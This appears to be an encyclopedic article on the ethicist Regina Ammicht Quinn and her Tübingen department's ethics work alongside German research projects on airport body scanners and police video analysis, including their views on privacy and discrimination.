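# Regina Ammicht Quinn and ethics in German technology projects at the Tübingen ethics centre (IZEW)

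## Ammicht Quinn's post and how her department works

Regina Ammicht Quinn (born 1957 in Stuttgart) is a Catholic theologian and ethicist. For many years she headed the department "Society, Culture and Technological Change" at the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW), the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen in south-west Germany. Since 2006, researchers at the centre have worked alongside engineers and computer scientists on technologies still in development, first airport body scanners, then video analysis for the police, and later robots and other digital systems. Public funders paid for most of this work, mainly Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF), renamed the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space in 2025.

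It is easy to document that the ethicists took part in the projects, but much harder to establish whether they changed the scanners, the software or German research practice. Part of the answer depends on who paid the ethicists and how closely they worked with the engineers.

### Career and offices

Ammicht Quinn came to technology from theology. The theological library catalogue IxTheo lists her as a theologian and professor of theological ethics in its entry *Ammicht Quinn, Regina 1957-*, and a newer version of the entry adds German studies. The three monographs in the University of Tübingen's *Ammicht Quinn Publikationen* are about theodicy, the question of how a good God can permit evil (1992), about the body, religion and sexuality (1999), and about happiness (2006). She also co-edited issues of the theological journal *Concilium* on the body, on human dignity and on sexual abuse in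 the Church.

Ammicht Quinn's book on the body and sexual ethics was relevant to security technology. One of the centre's first projects in the field, the European Union's TeraSec of 2006, dealt with terahertz radiation, which passes through clothing and can show a traveller's naked body on a screen, according to the University of Tübingen's *Completed Projects at the Research Focus Security Ethics*.

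She has also held political office, and was a state councillor (*Staatsrätin*) in Baden-Württemberg in October 2010, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Protokoll über die 100. Sitzung vom 6. Oktober 2010* (2010), in which the president of the state parliament notes her absence on official business.

Ammicht Quinn's main posts at the IZEW were head of department, board member and speaker. A scientific council with a member from every faculty of the university elects the three-person board, which chooses one or two of its members as speakers. Ammicht Quinn and Thomas Potthast, who holds the chair for the ethics, theory and history of the life sciences, became speakers in December 2014, according to the IZEW's *History of the Ethics Center*. She stepped down as speaker in November 2023, according to the centre's annual review, *Jahresrückblick 2023*.

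The centre's web pages are inconsistent about her present status. She gave a farewell lecture on 9 July 2024, titled "clean . pure . moral! Another report to an academy" (an allusion to Kafka). The IZEW's annual review, the *Jahresrückblick 2024*, records the lecture and lists the board as Potthast, Urban Wiesing and Jessica Heesen. Yet in November 2025 the centre still named her as head on its web page for the *Department of Society, Culture and Technological Change*. That page was plainly out of date, since it also listed Sol Martinez Demarco, Alexander Orlowski and Laura Schelenz as staff, and the IZEW says all three left in 2024.

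Ammicht Quinn's department no longer appears on the IZEW's organisation chart. As late as 2023, the IZEW (2023) sent out its newsletter under the names of three departments, including hers, but the chart in its *Jahresrückblick 2025* shows six research groups instead. Four are led by her former staff: Marco Krüger (security ethics), Heesen (media ethics, philosophy of technology and AI), Wulf Loh (robotics and AI) and Mone Spindler ("co-laborative" research and innovation). Jacqueline Bellon, a researcher at the centre, still used the department's name on her slides for a talk in May 2026 (Bellon 2026, *Wie ich schreibe*). It is unclear when Ammicht Quinn's headship formally ended, but in practice it was over by 2025.

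She remains partly involved. In 2025 she sat on the scientific council and co-led two small university-funded projects, one with Krüger on security and one with Heesen on the consequences of AI.

The centre advertised a full professorship in the ethics of scientific and technological innovation (IZEW, *Professur (W3) "Ethik der wissenschaftlichen und technologischen Innovation"*), with a deadline of 30 January 2025, and heard eight candidates on 19 and 20 May of that year. Sabine Ammon, a philosopher of design and technology, probably holds this chair. She was a professor at the Technical University of Berlin until 2026, and by July 2026 the centre's site had a profile of her under the same title (IZEW, *Prof. Dr. Sabine Ammon*). But neither text mentions Ammicht Quinn, and the centre had already divided the department's work among the group leaders, so there isn't enough evidence to call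 Ammon her successor.

### Ethics in the sciences

The IZEW predates its work on security. It grew out of a discussion group, "Ethics in the Natural Sciences", that met from 1985. A research centre followed in 1986 under Dietmar Mieth, a member of the Catholic theology faculty, like Ammicht Quinn. In 1990 the university founded the IZEW in its present form, on the recommendation of the state parliament. The "I" first stood for "inter-faculty" and has stood for "international" since 2009.

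From the beginning, the idea was that natural scientists should take up the ethical questions in their own research with help from ethicists, rather than hand the research to a committee for approval. The centre calls this programme "ethics in the sciences". The "in" refers to where the questions arise, which is "in and from the sciences" according to the centre's profile on the partnering website b2match, *Internationales Zentrum für Ethik in den Wissenschaften (IZEW), Universität Tübingen*. An ethicist who works this way must learn enough of the other discipline to see where a value judgement enters, such as in the choice of what a detector should count as suspicious, and argue the point with the people who made the choice. The centre also describes the programme as proven in research practice, but this claim should carry little weight because the centre is describing itself in a text meant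 to attract partners.

Ammicht Quinn gave her own version of the idea in a short article on AI and ethics, where she asked for a new way of thinking about ethics, "not as a bicycle brake". Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London and a member of the centre's international advisory board, discussed it in a January 2024 piece. The centre's ethics blog, BedenkZeiten, later reprinted the piece in *Das Blog-Jahr zu deinem Abschied*, a farewell volume for her. On Brownsword's reading, the task of ethics is to keep asking whether what science and technology offer really is progress, and what kind of society people want to live in. The point is not to slow things down, which would probably be futile anyway given the momentum behind some technologies.

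If ethics is no brake, it would be unfair to assess her department by counting the devices that its ethicists stopped, though it is less clear what to count instead. Her colleague Jonathan Lübke takes a slightly harder line in the same BedenkZeiten volume. He argues that ethical reflection asks what is right as well as what is feasible, and that it can yield a reasoned argument about whether developing a technology makes sense at all. For Lübke, then, "leave it" has to remain a possible result. Whether it can in a project that exists to build the technology is a difficult question, and it comes up again with each of the technologies.

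### The department, its people and its money

In reports from 2007 and 2011, the department was still called "Ethics and Culture". By 2019 its name covered society, culture and technological change, and the centre as a whole had over 30 projects and over 60 staff.

Security ethics, the first of the new subjects, began in 2006 after interest had grown in the future needs of aviation security, according to the University of Tübingen's *Research Focus Security Ethics*. It starts from the observation that security has become a central social value that people actively demand. It studies what security is worth, which other values, such as freedom or privacy, people give up for it, and who gives them up. The university calls the research focus unique in Germany. Its staff come from philosophy, political science, sociology, theology and law.

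Two further specialisms developed alongside it. Technology ethics is based on the view that developing a technology is a social process, which assumptions about people and the good life enter. Media ethics and information technology, under Heesen, covers privacy, global justice in access to information, and journalism. The University of Tübingen's *Research Focuses* also has a fourth heading, social cohesion, with one project, on ethnic segregation and crime. These headings overlap. In the project lists there, which date from about 2018, the segregation project is also listed under security ethics and media ethics, and a project on video evidence after terrorist attacks is listed under both security ethics and technology ethics.

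The department's staff page lists 23 researchers besides Ammicht Quinn. Of the twelve selected publications the University of Tübingen gives for security ethics, she is co-author of three and editor of two. The other seven are by colleagues, chiefly Krüger, and include the ethical report on a police camera system. Although the list is only a selection, it fits a department in which she set the direction and edited the handbooks while others did much of the work inside the projects.

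The researchers depend on grants. The IZEW's review of 2024 lists 25 different projects under four headings that match the groups her former staff now lead. The BMBF paid for 13 of them. The rest of the money came from the German Research Foundation, the state of Baden-Württemberg, foundations and charities, and the university itself. The centre asked candidates for the new professorship to have broad experience of raising such money.

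The BMBF's civil security research programme has been the most important source of funding for the security projects. The federal government started it in 2007 to fund non-military research on protecting people and infrastructure against terrorism, crime, accidents and natural disasters. Typically, the ministry funds a consortium for about three years, in which a university or research institute works with companies and future users, such as the police or fire services. Ethicists who depend on these grants probably work on whatever topics the ministry is calling for at the time. The IZEW may also have influenced those topics, since it took part in the scientific advisory committee for the 2012 to 2017 round of the programme.

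Some of this money went to projects that didn't involve developing a device. In VERSS (2014–2017), Ammicht Quinn and her co-authors asked what a fair distribution of security in a city would look like. They wrote guidelines for local officials that list criteria for judging a security measure alongside the aspects of justice it affects, with supplements on rural areas, disasters, people with disabilities and public participation. In a series of projects on disaster protection, researchers examine whom emergency plans leave out. In KOPHIS (2016–2019), they worked with people who receive care at home, and with their relatives, on how to support them in a crisis. In EKAMED (2020–2022), the task was to write an ethical guideline for the federal government's disaster medicine units. Researchers can study who bears the burdens of security more easily in these projects than in engineering projects,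 because there is no prototype to deliver.

### Ethics accompaniment and its two forms

Most of the department's technology work is what German funders call *ethische Begleitforschung*, here "ethics accompaniment", which is ethical research done while others are still developing the technology. The reason for starting then follows from the department's view of technology. If assumptions about normal bodies or suspicious behaviour enter a system during its design, a critic who arrives after the launch can only object to them. The drawback is that early on nobody knows exactly what the system will do or who will buy it, so the ethicist has to reason about uses that may never occur.

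There are two ways to organise this accompaniment. In parallel accompaniment, a separately funded project follows several technical projects from outside. In MuViT, for example, which started in May 2010 and ran for three years, researchers in social psychology, sociology, ethics and law at four universities had their own BMBF grant to support several technical teams working on pattern recognition and video tracking. The department's first large project on body scanners, THEBEN (2007–2010), also took this form. So does BRIDGE, which the IZEW announced in its *Aktuelles* in December 2025. Its researchers are to give legal and ethical support to ministry-funded projects on intelligent robots in environmental technology.

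In embedded accompaniment, the ethicists are part of the technical project, as a partner or subcontractor. In SECTOR (2014–2017), a consortium building a common information system for emergency services and police across Europe, the IZEW contributed a technology assessment, ethical monitoring and a workshop on designing privacy into the system. In MUSKAT (2014–2017), a project on cameras for finding suspects in crowds, it was a subcontractor of the Fraunhofer institute IOSB and was to write two expert reports.

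The ethicists are funded differently in the two cases, and one would expect that to matter. Ethicists with their own grant can criticise the engineers without risking their fee, but the engineers have little obligation to show them anything. A subcontractor sees the plans and sits in the meetings, but is paid by the organisation whose work it assesses.

Being in the same consortium does not guarantee influence either. Lübke writes that people with very different expertise are supposed to develop something together in research projects, but often each partner simply works through its own work packages and nobody integrates anything. Lübke refers here to a picture story that Spindler contributed to a 2017 volume in honour of Ammicht Quinn. According to its title, the story shows how "non-technical" aspects can presumably *not* be "integrated" into the development of technology.

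## Body scanners: ethicists alongside five development projects

### An early report for TeraSec

Ammicht Quinn's work on scanners began with an advisory report for TeraSec, which she and her colleague Andrea Pabst finished on 1 February 2007. TeraSec's engineers were developing one device to detect explosives and pathogens in nearby objects such as letters, and another to find explosives and other threats on people up to about 20 metres away. The long-range device raised harder questions because security staff could link it to video surveillance and scan a whole entrance hall, where nobody could ask for a different kind of check.

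In *Ethical Advisory Service for TeraSec*, Ammicht Quinn and Pabst judged the technology by four values: security, freedom, justice and privacy. On security, they argued that a scanner can reduce some risks but can't make anyone fully secure, and that checking everyone as a precaution puts everyone under suspicion. Freedom here meant being able to decide where, when and to whom one shows one's body. They thought better checks would make some travellers feel freer and others feel shut out of the mobility that the checks protect. Justice was at issue because staff who watch a hall can't look closely at everybody, and Ammicht Quinn and Pabst expected them to choose people by visible signs, such as whether someone is young, male, Arab or poor.

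The argument about privacy mattered most for the later projects. Engineers were already considering software that would find the intimate parts of the body and blur them on the screen. Ammicht Quinn and Pabst thought this would not solve the problem, because ideas of what is intimate vary with culture, religion and age. For someone with an amputated limb or an artificial anus, the most intimate detail may be somewhere the software doesn't blur. They preferred a system that shows only the hidden object, or just sounds a signal, but warned that even this would probably single out people with certain disabilities.

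They recommended that airports store no images, train their staff in ethics, and offer a metal detector and hand search to anyone who wanted one, without putting that person at a disadvantage or under suspicion. They wanted staff to use long-range scanning only in situations of special urgency until engineers could process the images as they had proposed. In 2011, after more than three years of working alongside engineers, Ammicht Quinn's team defended mostly the same positions, with more detail and a better argument.

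### THEBEN and how the scanners work

THEBEN was a case of parallel accompaniment. From 1 October 2007 to 31 December 2010, a Tübingen team followed five other BMBF-funded projects: HANDHELD, TEKZAS, TERAcam, TeraTom and THz-Videocam. Ammicht Quinn directed the team and Benjamin Rampp coordinated it, according to the IZEW's *THEBEN*.

All five projects used terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light. These waves pass through clothing but not through water, metal, plastic or ceramics, so a scanner can reveal a ceramic knife or plastic explosive that a metal detector would miss. It also shows the naked skin, because skin contains water. Unlike X-rays, terahertz waves don't ionise tissue, but in 2011 there were no long-term health studies of scanners that emit them.

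Two technical choices matter for the ethics. The first is between passive and active scanners. A passive scanner only measures radiation that a person gives off or reflects from the surroundings, and its pictures look flat and schematic. An active scanner illuminates the person with artificial waves, which cast shadows and make the body look three-dimensional and more naked. The second choice is between a portal, which a traveller knowingly enters, and a stand-off system, which can scan people from a distance without their knowledge.

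In the project's final report, *Terahertz-Detektionssysteme*, Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues (2011) describe their role as that of a "partner" in designing the technology. The term comes from team member Michael Nagenborg and means a position between the engineer who takes part and the critic who watches from outside. In *„It’ll turn your heart black you can trust“*, Ammicht Quinn and Rampp (2009) explain that an ethicist in this role prompts engineers to think through morally significant choices between ways of building a device, such as whether to show a body or a schematic figure.

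The team also held two workshops. At the first, in March 2009, participants discussed whether software could abstract the images automatically and in real time, and whether someone could later reconstruct a naked picture from the data. The second, in July 2010, was about travellers with disabilities. The team wrote a guide for researchers and policymakers, with a list of questions for spotting ethical conflicts in planned or current research.

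In their final report, the ethicists named no design decision that any of the five teams changed on their advice, so it is hard to tell how much the partnership affected work in the laboratories. They took the developers' stated goals as given and left open whether the scanners worked, but noted that a less effective scanner would change the ethical balance.

### Acceptance, acceptability and the weighing of goods

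While THEBEN was running, German opinion about scanners shifted quickly. In October 2008 the European Commission approved them for airports, and politicians and the press attacked the "naked scanner" so strongly that the general approval was suspended within weeks. After a failed attempt to bomb an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, public discussion turned to what scanners could prevent, and "body scanner" became the usual name. In June 2010 the Commission began to call them "security scanners", though the devices had not changed. At about that time it also described their use across Europe as very uneven.

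The public rejected body scanners in 2008 but was much closer to accepting them a year later. Part of the change had a good reason, since manufacturers could now offer abstracted images. But fear also played a part, and Ammicht Quinn and Rampp are suspicious of acceptance that rests on fear. They compare repeated, unspecific warnings of terrorism to a 1920 psychology experiment in which researchers taught a small child to fear a white rat by striking a steel plate behind his head. A public conditioned in this way may accept almost any measure.

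Ammicht Quinn and colleagues therefore ask about acceptability, meaning whether there are good reasons to accept a scanner. They refuse to use ethics to win acceptance, a job they say advertisers do much better. Acceptance still matters to them, because public resistance often stems from an ethical problem, and acceptance is unlikely to last if nobody deals with that problem. Where people do accept a measure, an ethicist should check whether their acceptance fits with democratic principles and with what is right, or whether someone has exploited their fear.

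The team weighed goods against each other to decide what is acceptable, but they objected to the usual practice of weighing security against freedom. Freedom consists of fairly specific rights that belong to individuals, while security is much vaguer, and politicians can stretch it to cover nearly everything the state does. One traveller's wish not to show her body is then weighed against everyone's wish to stay alive, and it is overridden before anyone has examined the scanner itself.

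Appeals to the "lesser evil" have a similar flaw. The worse the attack people imagine, the more harm they will permit to prevent it, and there is no obvious limit to what they can imagine. The team also rejects the idea that survival outweighs every other consideration. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp write that survival is necessary for a good life but not sufficient.

They propose making the claim to security more precise by asking, following the political scientist David Baldwin, whose security is at stake, which values it protects, against what danger, how much of it is enough, by what means and with what sacrifices. This allows a more useful comparison than weighing two abstract concepts against each other. For an airport scanner, the answer might be that passengers gain some protection against non-metallic weapons, while people with something medical under their clothes bear much of the burden.

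The 2011 report adds several rules for the weighing. No fundamental right may be given up entirely for another, and it must be possible to evaluate whether a security technology works. No minority may be unduly disadvantaged, even if a larger number of people would benefit.

The team's own scale isn't neutral, because it gives freedom priority on the ground that the state provides security in order to preserve freedom. The team draws on Kant and social contract theory, but also cites Hobbes, for whom people give up their freedom to the state in exchange for safety. The report has little to persuade a reader who sides with Hobbes, especially as the team never tried to measure how much security the scanners would add.

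### The stick figure and the stoma bag

By 2010 the standard solution to the "naked scanner" problem was to show the guard a stick figure instead of the scan. Software analyses the scan and marks the figure wherever it finds something. This works well for most travellers, because nobody sees their body and there is nothing to mark.

Suppose a traveller wears a stoma bag, which collects waste from an artificial opening in the abdomen. The old metal detector would probably not have detected it. The scanner does, but the software of the time could determine little more than whether an object was there. It can't distinguish the bag from a packet of explosive, so it marks the abdomen on the stick figure. The guard has to treat the mark as suspicious, and the traveller has to show or explain what she normally keeps hidden, even though the stick figure protects other travellers' privacy.

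Ammicht Quinn and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in the software that people carry nothing under their clothes. This is false for people with breast prostheses, insulin ports, urine bags or incontinence pads, and can be false for menstruating women and people with piercings. Transgender travellers risk revealing bodily features that they can usually conceal. The team acknowledges that scanners do help some disabled travellers, because metal implants no longer set off an alarm.

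The team doubts that security is a good enough reason to make these travellers put up with some embarrassment, even though it protects everyone's life and may matter more. They accept that good reasons can justify unequal treatment, and that reducing a security risk could be one of them. But the people affected already face discrimination in many other areas of life, and the scanner would add to it only because it can't distinguish a medical device from a weapon. It would be unfair to make them bear the consequences of this technical weakness.

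The authors say that better object recognition might change this answer. Until then, they demand that only the guard responsible see the stick figure. In the first German field trial, at Hamburg airport, bystanders could see the images too. The authors also demand that travellers be able to choose another kind of check without giving a reason.

The second demand is weaker than it looks. The team wants the alternative to the scanner, a metal detector and a pat-down, to be about as secure. But a pat-down thorough enough to find plastic explosive will also find a stoma bag. The traveller can choose how she reveals the bag, which has some value, but she probably can't keep it private.

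### Where scanners are acceptable, and on what conditions

Besides airports, the developers and security agencies named railway stations, stadiums, schools and public offices as possible sites for body scanners. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues judged each kind of place by how strict its existing rules are on what people may carry, and by how close it is to everyday life.

| Place | Verdict | Conditions and exceptions |
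|---|---|---|
| Airports and other critical infrastructure | Acceptable in principle | Automatic abstraction, visible or clearly marked scanners, an alternative check |
| Stadiums and event halls | Not acceptable without much better automatic recognition | With such software, conceivable as a visible portal, with no storage and an alternative check |
| Schools and public offices | Inappropriate in normal times | Conceivable under an acute, specific threat, on the same terms as in stadiums |
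| Local public transport and railways | Inappropriate in normal times | Conceivable under a specific threat, on the same terms |
| Public squares | Ruled out | Events with special security needs count as stadiums |

Airports ban a long list of objects, and most passengers accept being searched for them. Buses have few bans beyond the general law on weapons, so a scanner would reveal many things that people are entitled to carry. The team argues that airport-style checks would destroy the open, everyday character of public transport. It doesn't claim that buses and trains are safer, and it mentions the attacks on the Tokyo underground in 1995, on trains in Madrid in 2004 and on London transport in 2005.

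This is a sensible way to stop a technology from spreading unnoticed from one setting to another, but it relies heavily on existing rules. A government that wanted scanners in railway stations could ban more objects there, then cite the ban as justification. The appeal to everyday life would still count against the scanners, but that standard is looser and easier to dispute.

For any use at all, the report sets eight conditions:

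1. Long-term studies must show that the scanners do not endanger health.
2. Operators store no images. The team admits that this makes it harder to find out why a scanner missed something, but considers the gain from storage too small for the risk of misuse.
3. Software abstracts the images automatically, because if a person did it, that person would still see the naked body.
4. Travellers can choose an alternative check, and choosing it must not make them suspects.
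5. Nobody scans people secretly or without their consent.
6. Travellers receive information about how the scanner and the security process work.
7. Someone decides who may own and operate a scanner, and on what terms.
8. Operators keep evaluating the scanners, including whether they really increase security or merely shift the danger elsewhere.

The fourth and fifth conditions are linked, because a traveller can't opt out of a scan she doesn't know about. The team therefore rejects hidden scanning, even though it might deter attackers. Hidden scanning would also put everyone else present under permanent suspicion.

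In the report, Ammicht Quinn and colleagues also recommend to the ministry that future ethics research again run parallel to the technical projects and stay organisationally separate from them, unlike the embedded work in the later MUSKAT project. They argue that a separate team can compare several technologies and use what it learns from one project in another. They don't mention independence, which seems the stronger argument. They had also just carried out this kind of project themselves, so their view that it had worked well isn't impartial evidence.

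In the same list, they ask the technical projects to work on where and how people would use the scanners, rather than leave all the social questions to the ethicists. Most of the projects had named the airport as their example without looking closely at matters such as storage, hidden scanning or who would read the images.

### KRETA and the "normal" body

THEBEN's findings on disability led to further research. The project received extra money in 2010 for a short study of disabled air travellers. The BMBF then funded a follow-up, KRETA, from 2011 to 2014, again under Ammicht Quinn. According to the IZEW's *KRETA*, the team started from the finding that scanners work with a socially produced image of the normal body and treat deviations from it as possible threats.

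The researchers bought a body scanner, which stood in Tübingen from September 2011, and used it for psychological studies and to produce images for analysis. They also planned interviews and observations at an airport, according to the University of Tübingen's *KRETA*. For a workshop that month, the IZEW (2011) invited people who wore prostheses, urine bags or medical equipment, or whose sex characteristics were ambiguous, to take part in the research. These methods were new for the ethicists, who in THEBEN had mostly reasoned about such travellers from the way the technology worked.

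In *Technikethische Werte im Konflikt*, Thilo Hagendorff (2015), a member of the KRETA team, took the argument further than the THEBEN report. Hagendorff explains that some scanner software compares each traveller with a template of a symmetrical normal body. A pistol disturbs the match, but so does a prosthesis, and sweat can cause a false alarm because water absorbs the waves. Some scanners use separate male and female templates, so a transgender traveller may have to disclose their sex against their will. Manufacturers could make the software gender-neutral, but that would cost more and add a few seconds to each scan. Hagendorff concludes that efficiency has outweighed the risk of traumatic exposure.

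He also argues that a value judgement is harder to challenge once engineers have built it into a machine. A traveller could argue with a guard who thought that her body looked wrong, but she can't argue with the template, and the guard will simply follow the display. Hagendorff suggests that these side effects may count against body scanners altogether, whereas the THEBEN team had found scanners acceptable at airports under certain conditions. His practical demands are still similar to the team's. He wants an opt-out at any time, openness about how the scanners work, and technical changes that protect travellers even if the machine then performs less well. He explains how the harm arises but doesn't show how often, since he gives no false-alarm rates and explicitly presumes that follow-up searches rarely turn up weapons.

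According to *Forschungsprojekt KRETA* (Ammicht Quinn, Beimborn and colleagues, 2016), the project aimed to examine scanners from the standpoint of justice and feed the results back into their development and use.

### German airports since then

Airport practice has moved towards some of THEBEN's conditions. In 2011 Germany had no specific law on body scanners, and the Federal Police ran its field trials under general data protection law. The team called for a proper legal framework. European Union rules now permit passenger scanners that don't use ionising radiation, and they set minimum conditions for their use, according to a federal government answer to the Bundestag in the 2017–2021 term.

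In February 2025 Frankfurt airport introduced a scanner that passengers walk through without stopping to hold a pose. Dharma (2025) reports in *Frankfurt Airport introduces AI-powered security scanners* that the Federal Police had approved the system, the QPS Walk2000 from the German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz, for full-scale use after a trial in Terminal 1. The walk-through design addresses one of THEBEN's objections, that people who can't raise their arms, or can do so only in pain, had to disclose a disability that the old checks never revealed.

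The new scanner also uses AI to detect objects. This won't help a traveller with a stoma bag if the software only gets better at detecting that something is there, without recognising what it is. Official approval also can't establish that travellers can ask for the alternative check without attracting suspicion, since that depends on how the guards treat them.

The available evidence does not show that THEBEN brought about any of these changes. Peter Schaar, then the federal data protection commissioner, also demanded that scanners store no data, and those in the Hamburg trial already stored none. Engineers were thinking about privacy software before THEBEN began. The ethicists' most distinctive contribution was to insist that the stick figure fails people with hidden disabilities. The clearest result was more research, first the extra study in 2010 and then KRETA. Hagendorff wrote in 2015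 that the disadvantages for these travellers had still not received enough attention in either the development or the use of scanners.

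## Police video analysis: ethicists as project partners

Software that analyses video can check everyone in a station or market square at once, whereas an airport scanner checks one traveller at a time, usually with the traveller's knowledge. Ammicht Quinn's department began working on video analysis in 2010, first from outside the technical projects and later as a subcontractor in one.

### Pattern recognition and video tracking

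With ordinary video surveillance, somebody has to watch the screens. "Intelligent" systems add software that picks out the scenes worth watching. Koch, Held and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligente Videoüberwachung* how this software works. In pattern recognition, it first evens out contrast and lighting. It then extracts a few features from the picture, such as how many pixels of similar colour lie close together, and often treats anything that isn't changing as background. It uses these features to sort what it has found into categories, such as kinds of behaviour. In video tracking, the software detects an object in one frame, finds it again in the following frames and works out its path. To recognise a fight, a system might combine the two by working out which objects are people, classifying their gestures and relating the gestures to their movements.

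Experts can set the criteria by writing rules that describe, say, a typical drug deal. Developers can instead collect and label examples, such as footage of aggressive behaviour, and adjust a statistical model until it classifies them correctly. Or they can let the software divide the footage by itself, in the simplest case into usual and unusual events. Each of these methods can introduce prejudice. An expert's rules may rest on a stereotype, the examples may show mainly one group of people, and an unusual event may be harmless.

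Koch and colleagues also distinguish automated systems, which alert a person who then decides what to do, from automatic ones, which act on their own. They write that German law doesn't allow fully automatic systems to carry out security tasks. But even when a human operator makes the decision, the alarm may already have narrowed the operator's judgement.

### MuViT and its handbook

The parallel project, MuViT, ran until September 2013. Ethicists under Ammicht Quinn worked on it with sociologists in Potsdam, social psychologists in Würzburg, and lawyers in Würzburg and Freiburg. No public authority in Germany was using intelligent video surveillance at the time, so the researchers had to estimate its effects from laboratory studies, interviews and research on ordinary cameras.

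In the laboratory, people who had heard that the surveillance was intelligent reported a sharp rise in stress at first. They also avoided the monitored room more than people under ordinary cameras did. They soon got used to it, but Koch and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because once most people are used to a technology, they may pay less attention to the harm it does to minorities.

The sociologists found that developers disagreed about what they were trying to detect. Some thought criminal behaviour was much the same everywhere, so a computer could learn to detect it. Others thought it depended so heavily on culture and situation that a computer could capture very little of it. Police officers were sceptical too, and saw the software at best as an aid to their experience. Transport companies, which hoped to avoid financial losses, were more confident that it would work.

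The handbook based on this research appeared in 2015. Ammicht Quinn edited it, and the main authors were Heiner Koch, Cornelius Held, Tobias Matzner and Julia Krumm. They wrote it for people who fund or carry out research, for operators, and for politicians who decide whether to use the technology. They stress that it isn't a manual for introducing intelligent surveillance correctly, because readers must remain free to decide against it. The checklists cover four kinds of decision:

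| Decision | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|
| Whether to fund research | Could armies or repressive states use the technology? Are there more socially acceptable ways to solve the problem? Do the people affected have a say? |
| How to develop a system | Who checks what a learning system learns? Which harmless deviations set off an alarm? How can users report and correct errors? |
| Whether to use it | Is the purpose justified, and is it likely to change later? Who bears the financial and social costs, and who benefits? |
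| How to operate it | Does the operator train guards to interpret alarms and avoid discrimination? Who is responsible for mistakes? Who inspects the system, and how often? |

The paper is not entirely consistent about the freedom to say no. Its discussion of military and repressive uses states that halting technical development is neither possible nor necessarily desirable. Funders could still reject a project on this view, but they would have little reason to think that doing so would achieve much.

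The main worry about errors is the false alarm, which may lead guards to check someone who has done nothing. If the system adapts to its surroundings, even the guards may not know what caused the alarm. Koch and colleagues suggest keeping a detailed log of everything staff do in response to alarms, so that someone can later see whether one group suffers more than others. They admit that such a log also creates a new risk, since an employer could use it to monitor the guards.

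The handbook's most useful part is its account of discrimination. A system that flags unusual ways of walking will keep flagging people with a walking disability. This is discrimination, because there is no objective reason to think them dangerous. It is harder to judge a system that watches young men more closely in a place where, statistically, they commit much of the violence, since most of those it watches have given no cause for suspicion. A system that reacts to punching movements is likely to discriminate only when it makes recognition mistakes. This suggests that developers should choose criteria as close as possible to the harmful act.

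The legal chapter is less strict. According to it, accidentally flagging a disabled person is doubtful as a case of indirect discrimination in law, since an operator's brief look has no further consequences. That may be true of a single look, but the argument doesn't cover repeated approaches. In the ethicists' example of a shopping centre, a visitor on crutches may find it unpleasant to go there if guards keep approaching her, even with good intentions.

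The authors argue that software can't bear responsibility because it can't understand moral arguments or act on them. They want funders, developers and operators to agree in advance who is responsible for what. Lawyers can then decide who is liable for a wrongful arrest, but moral responsibility must lie with individuals who can change something. This is sensible, but it gives little guidance when dozens of people could each have changed a small part of the system.

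The handbook also contains a worked example about a market square where people deal drugs at night and have attacked passers-by. The city wants software to detect fights, drug deals and people lying on the ground. The ethicists call this highly problematic and prefer alternatives such as social work. They argue that cameras would only move the drug trade elsewhere, while everyone who crosses the square might feel pressure to behave inconspicuously. The lawyers conclude that existing police law doesn't permit the system, but that its use would not be disproportionate under a suitable new law.

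One argument for the technology is that it protects privacy, because operators need to look only at the scenes the software flags. Koch and colleagues reply that software that did this well would also be cheap to use, so operators would install it in places that nobody watches today. People might then lose more privacy overall, even if each camera intruded less.

The handbook came out about two years after MuViT ended, too late to guide the projects MuViT had supported. It has no chapter on how the engineers in those projects responded to the advice.

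### MUSKAT and FLORIDA

In MUSKAT the ethicists worked inside the technical project, although the THEBEN team had advised the ministry to keep ethics research separate. The project had a total budget of €2.3 million, and Fraunhofer IOSB in Karlsruhe coordinated it until 2017. Ammicht Quinn led the ethics work, and Krüger and Katrin Geske were the researchers, according to IZEW's *MUSKAT*.

The engineers wanted to help the police deal with violence around football matches. According to *A multi-sensor technology for improving security at complex scenarios* (Pagel, Moßgraber and colleagues, 2015), about 3,000 federal police officers secure the fans' journeys every weekend, along with state forces. When someone commits an offence, the police must pick out that person from the peaceful fans, and a court needs a complete chain of evidence to convict. The planned system linked hand-held cameras,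 overview cameras and an operations centre so that officers could track a suspect and secure the evidence.

The engineers presented this precision as a benefit to everyone else in the crowd, since officers who can follow the right person are less likely to accuse a bystander. It might prevent some false accusations, but the ethicists' objection to the market square applies here as well. The police would have to film a great many people to find a few offenders, and better tracking would put everyone filmed under closer observation.

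According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *Detection of criminals in crowds in complex operational situations (MUSKAT)*, legal and ethical compatibility had the highest priority from the beginning. The plan was for lawyers at the University of Kassel to use a method called KORA to turn abstract legal requirements into proposals for the technical design, in constant exchange with every other part of the project.

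The first of the ethicists' two reports covered the technology, including the assumptions and values built into it. In the second, they were to examine its effects on society and develop alternative approaches to the same security problems. This left them free to conclude that football violence called for something other than cameras, but such a conclusion would have been of little use to a consortium whose goal was a working demonstrator.

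Krüger (2018) wrote the report on society, the 81-page *Gesellschaftsethisches Gutachten zum Projekt „Multisensoriell gestützte Erfassung von Straftätern in Menschenmengen“*. He evaluates the good and bad consequences that video tracking could have in complex police operations, chiefly at football matches, and aims to inform the debate about the technology. The report is dated January 2018, after the project had ended, so the final version could no longer affect the demonstrator, although the engineers may have heard much of it earlier.

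The engineers describe a more direct role for ethics. In *A legally compliant multi-sensor system for security enhancement and real-time situation awareness*, Pagel, Moßgraber and colleagues (2016) use MUSKAT to show how developers can take legal and ethical guidelines into account in every phase. Krüger and Geske are the last two of the paper's sixteen authors, so they presumably accepted this description. The description also fits Krüger's report if the ethicists gave practical advice during the project and kept the wider questions for their written work. The IZEW likewise speaks of continuous assessment and support. But Fraunhofer IOSB mentions no method for ethics comparable to KORA, so it is easier to see how the lawyers could have shaped the system than how the ethicists could have.

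FLORIDA was a German-Austrian project that ran from November 2016 to February 2019, according to IZEW's *Department of Safety ethics*. The partners developed software for analysing large amounts of video, such as the recordings that witnesses provide after a terrorist attack. The IZEW studied how the police could collect, process and analyse this material in an ethically acceptable way. The police can use signs to warn people about their own cameras, but not about private recordings, because nobody knows in advance which of these will become evidence.

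The ethicists had also looked at large-scale data analysis in an earlier study, SmartSec (2015), whose authors included Krüger, Ammicht Quinn and Matthias Leese. According to the University of Tübingen, it dealt with the discrimination that such analysis can cause and whether people can defend their human rights by challenging security decisions based on algorithms.

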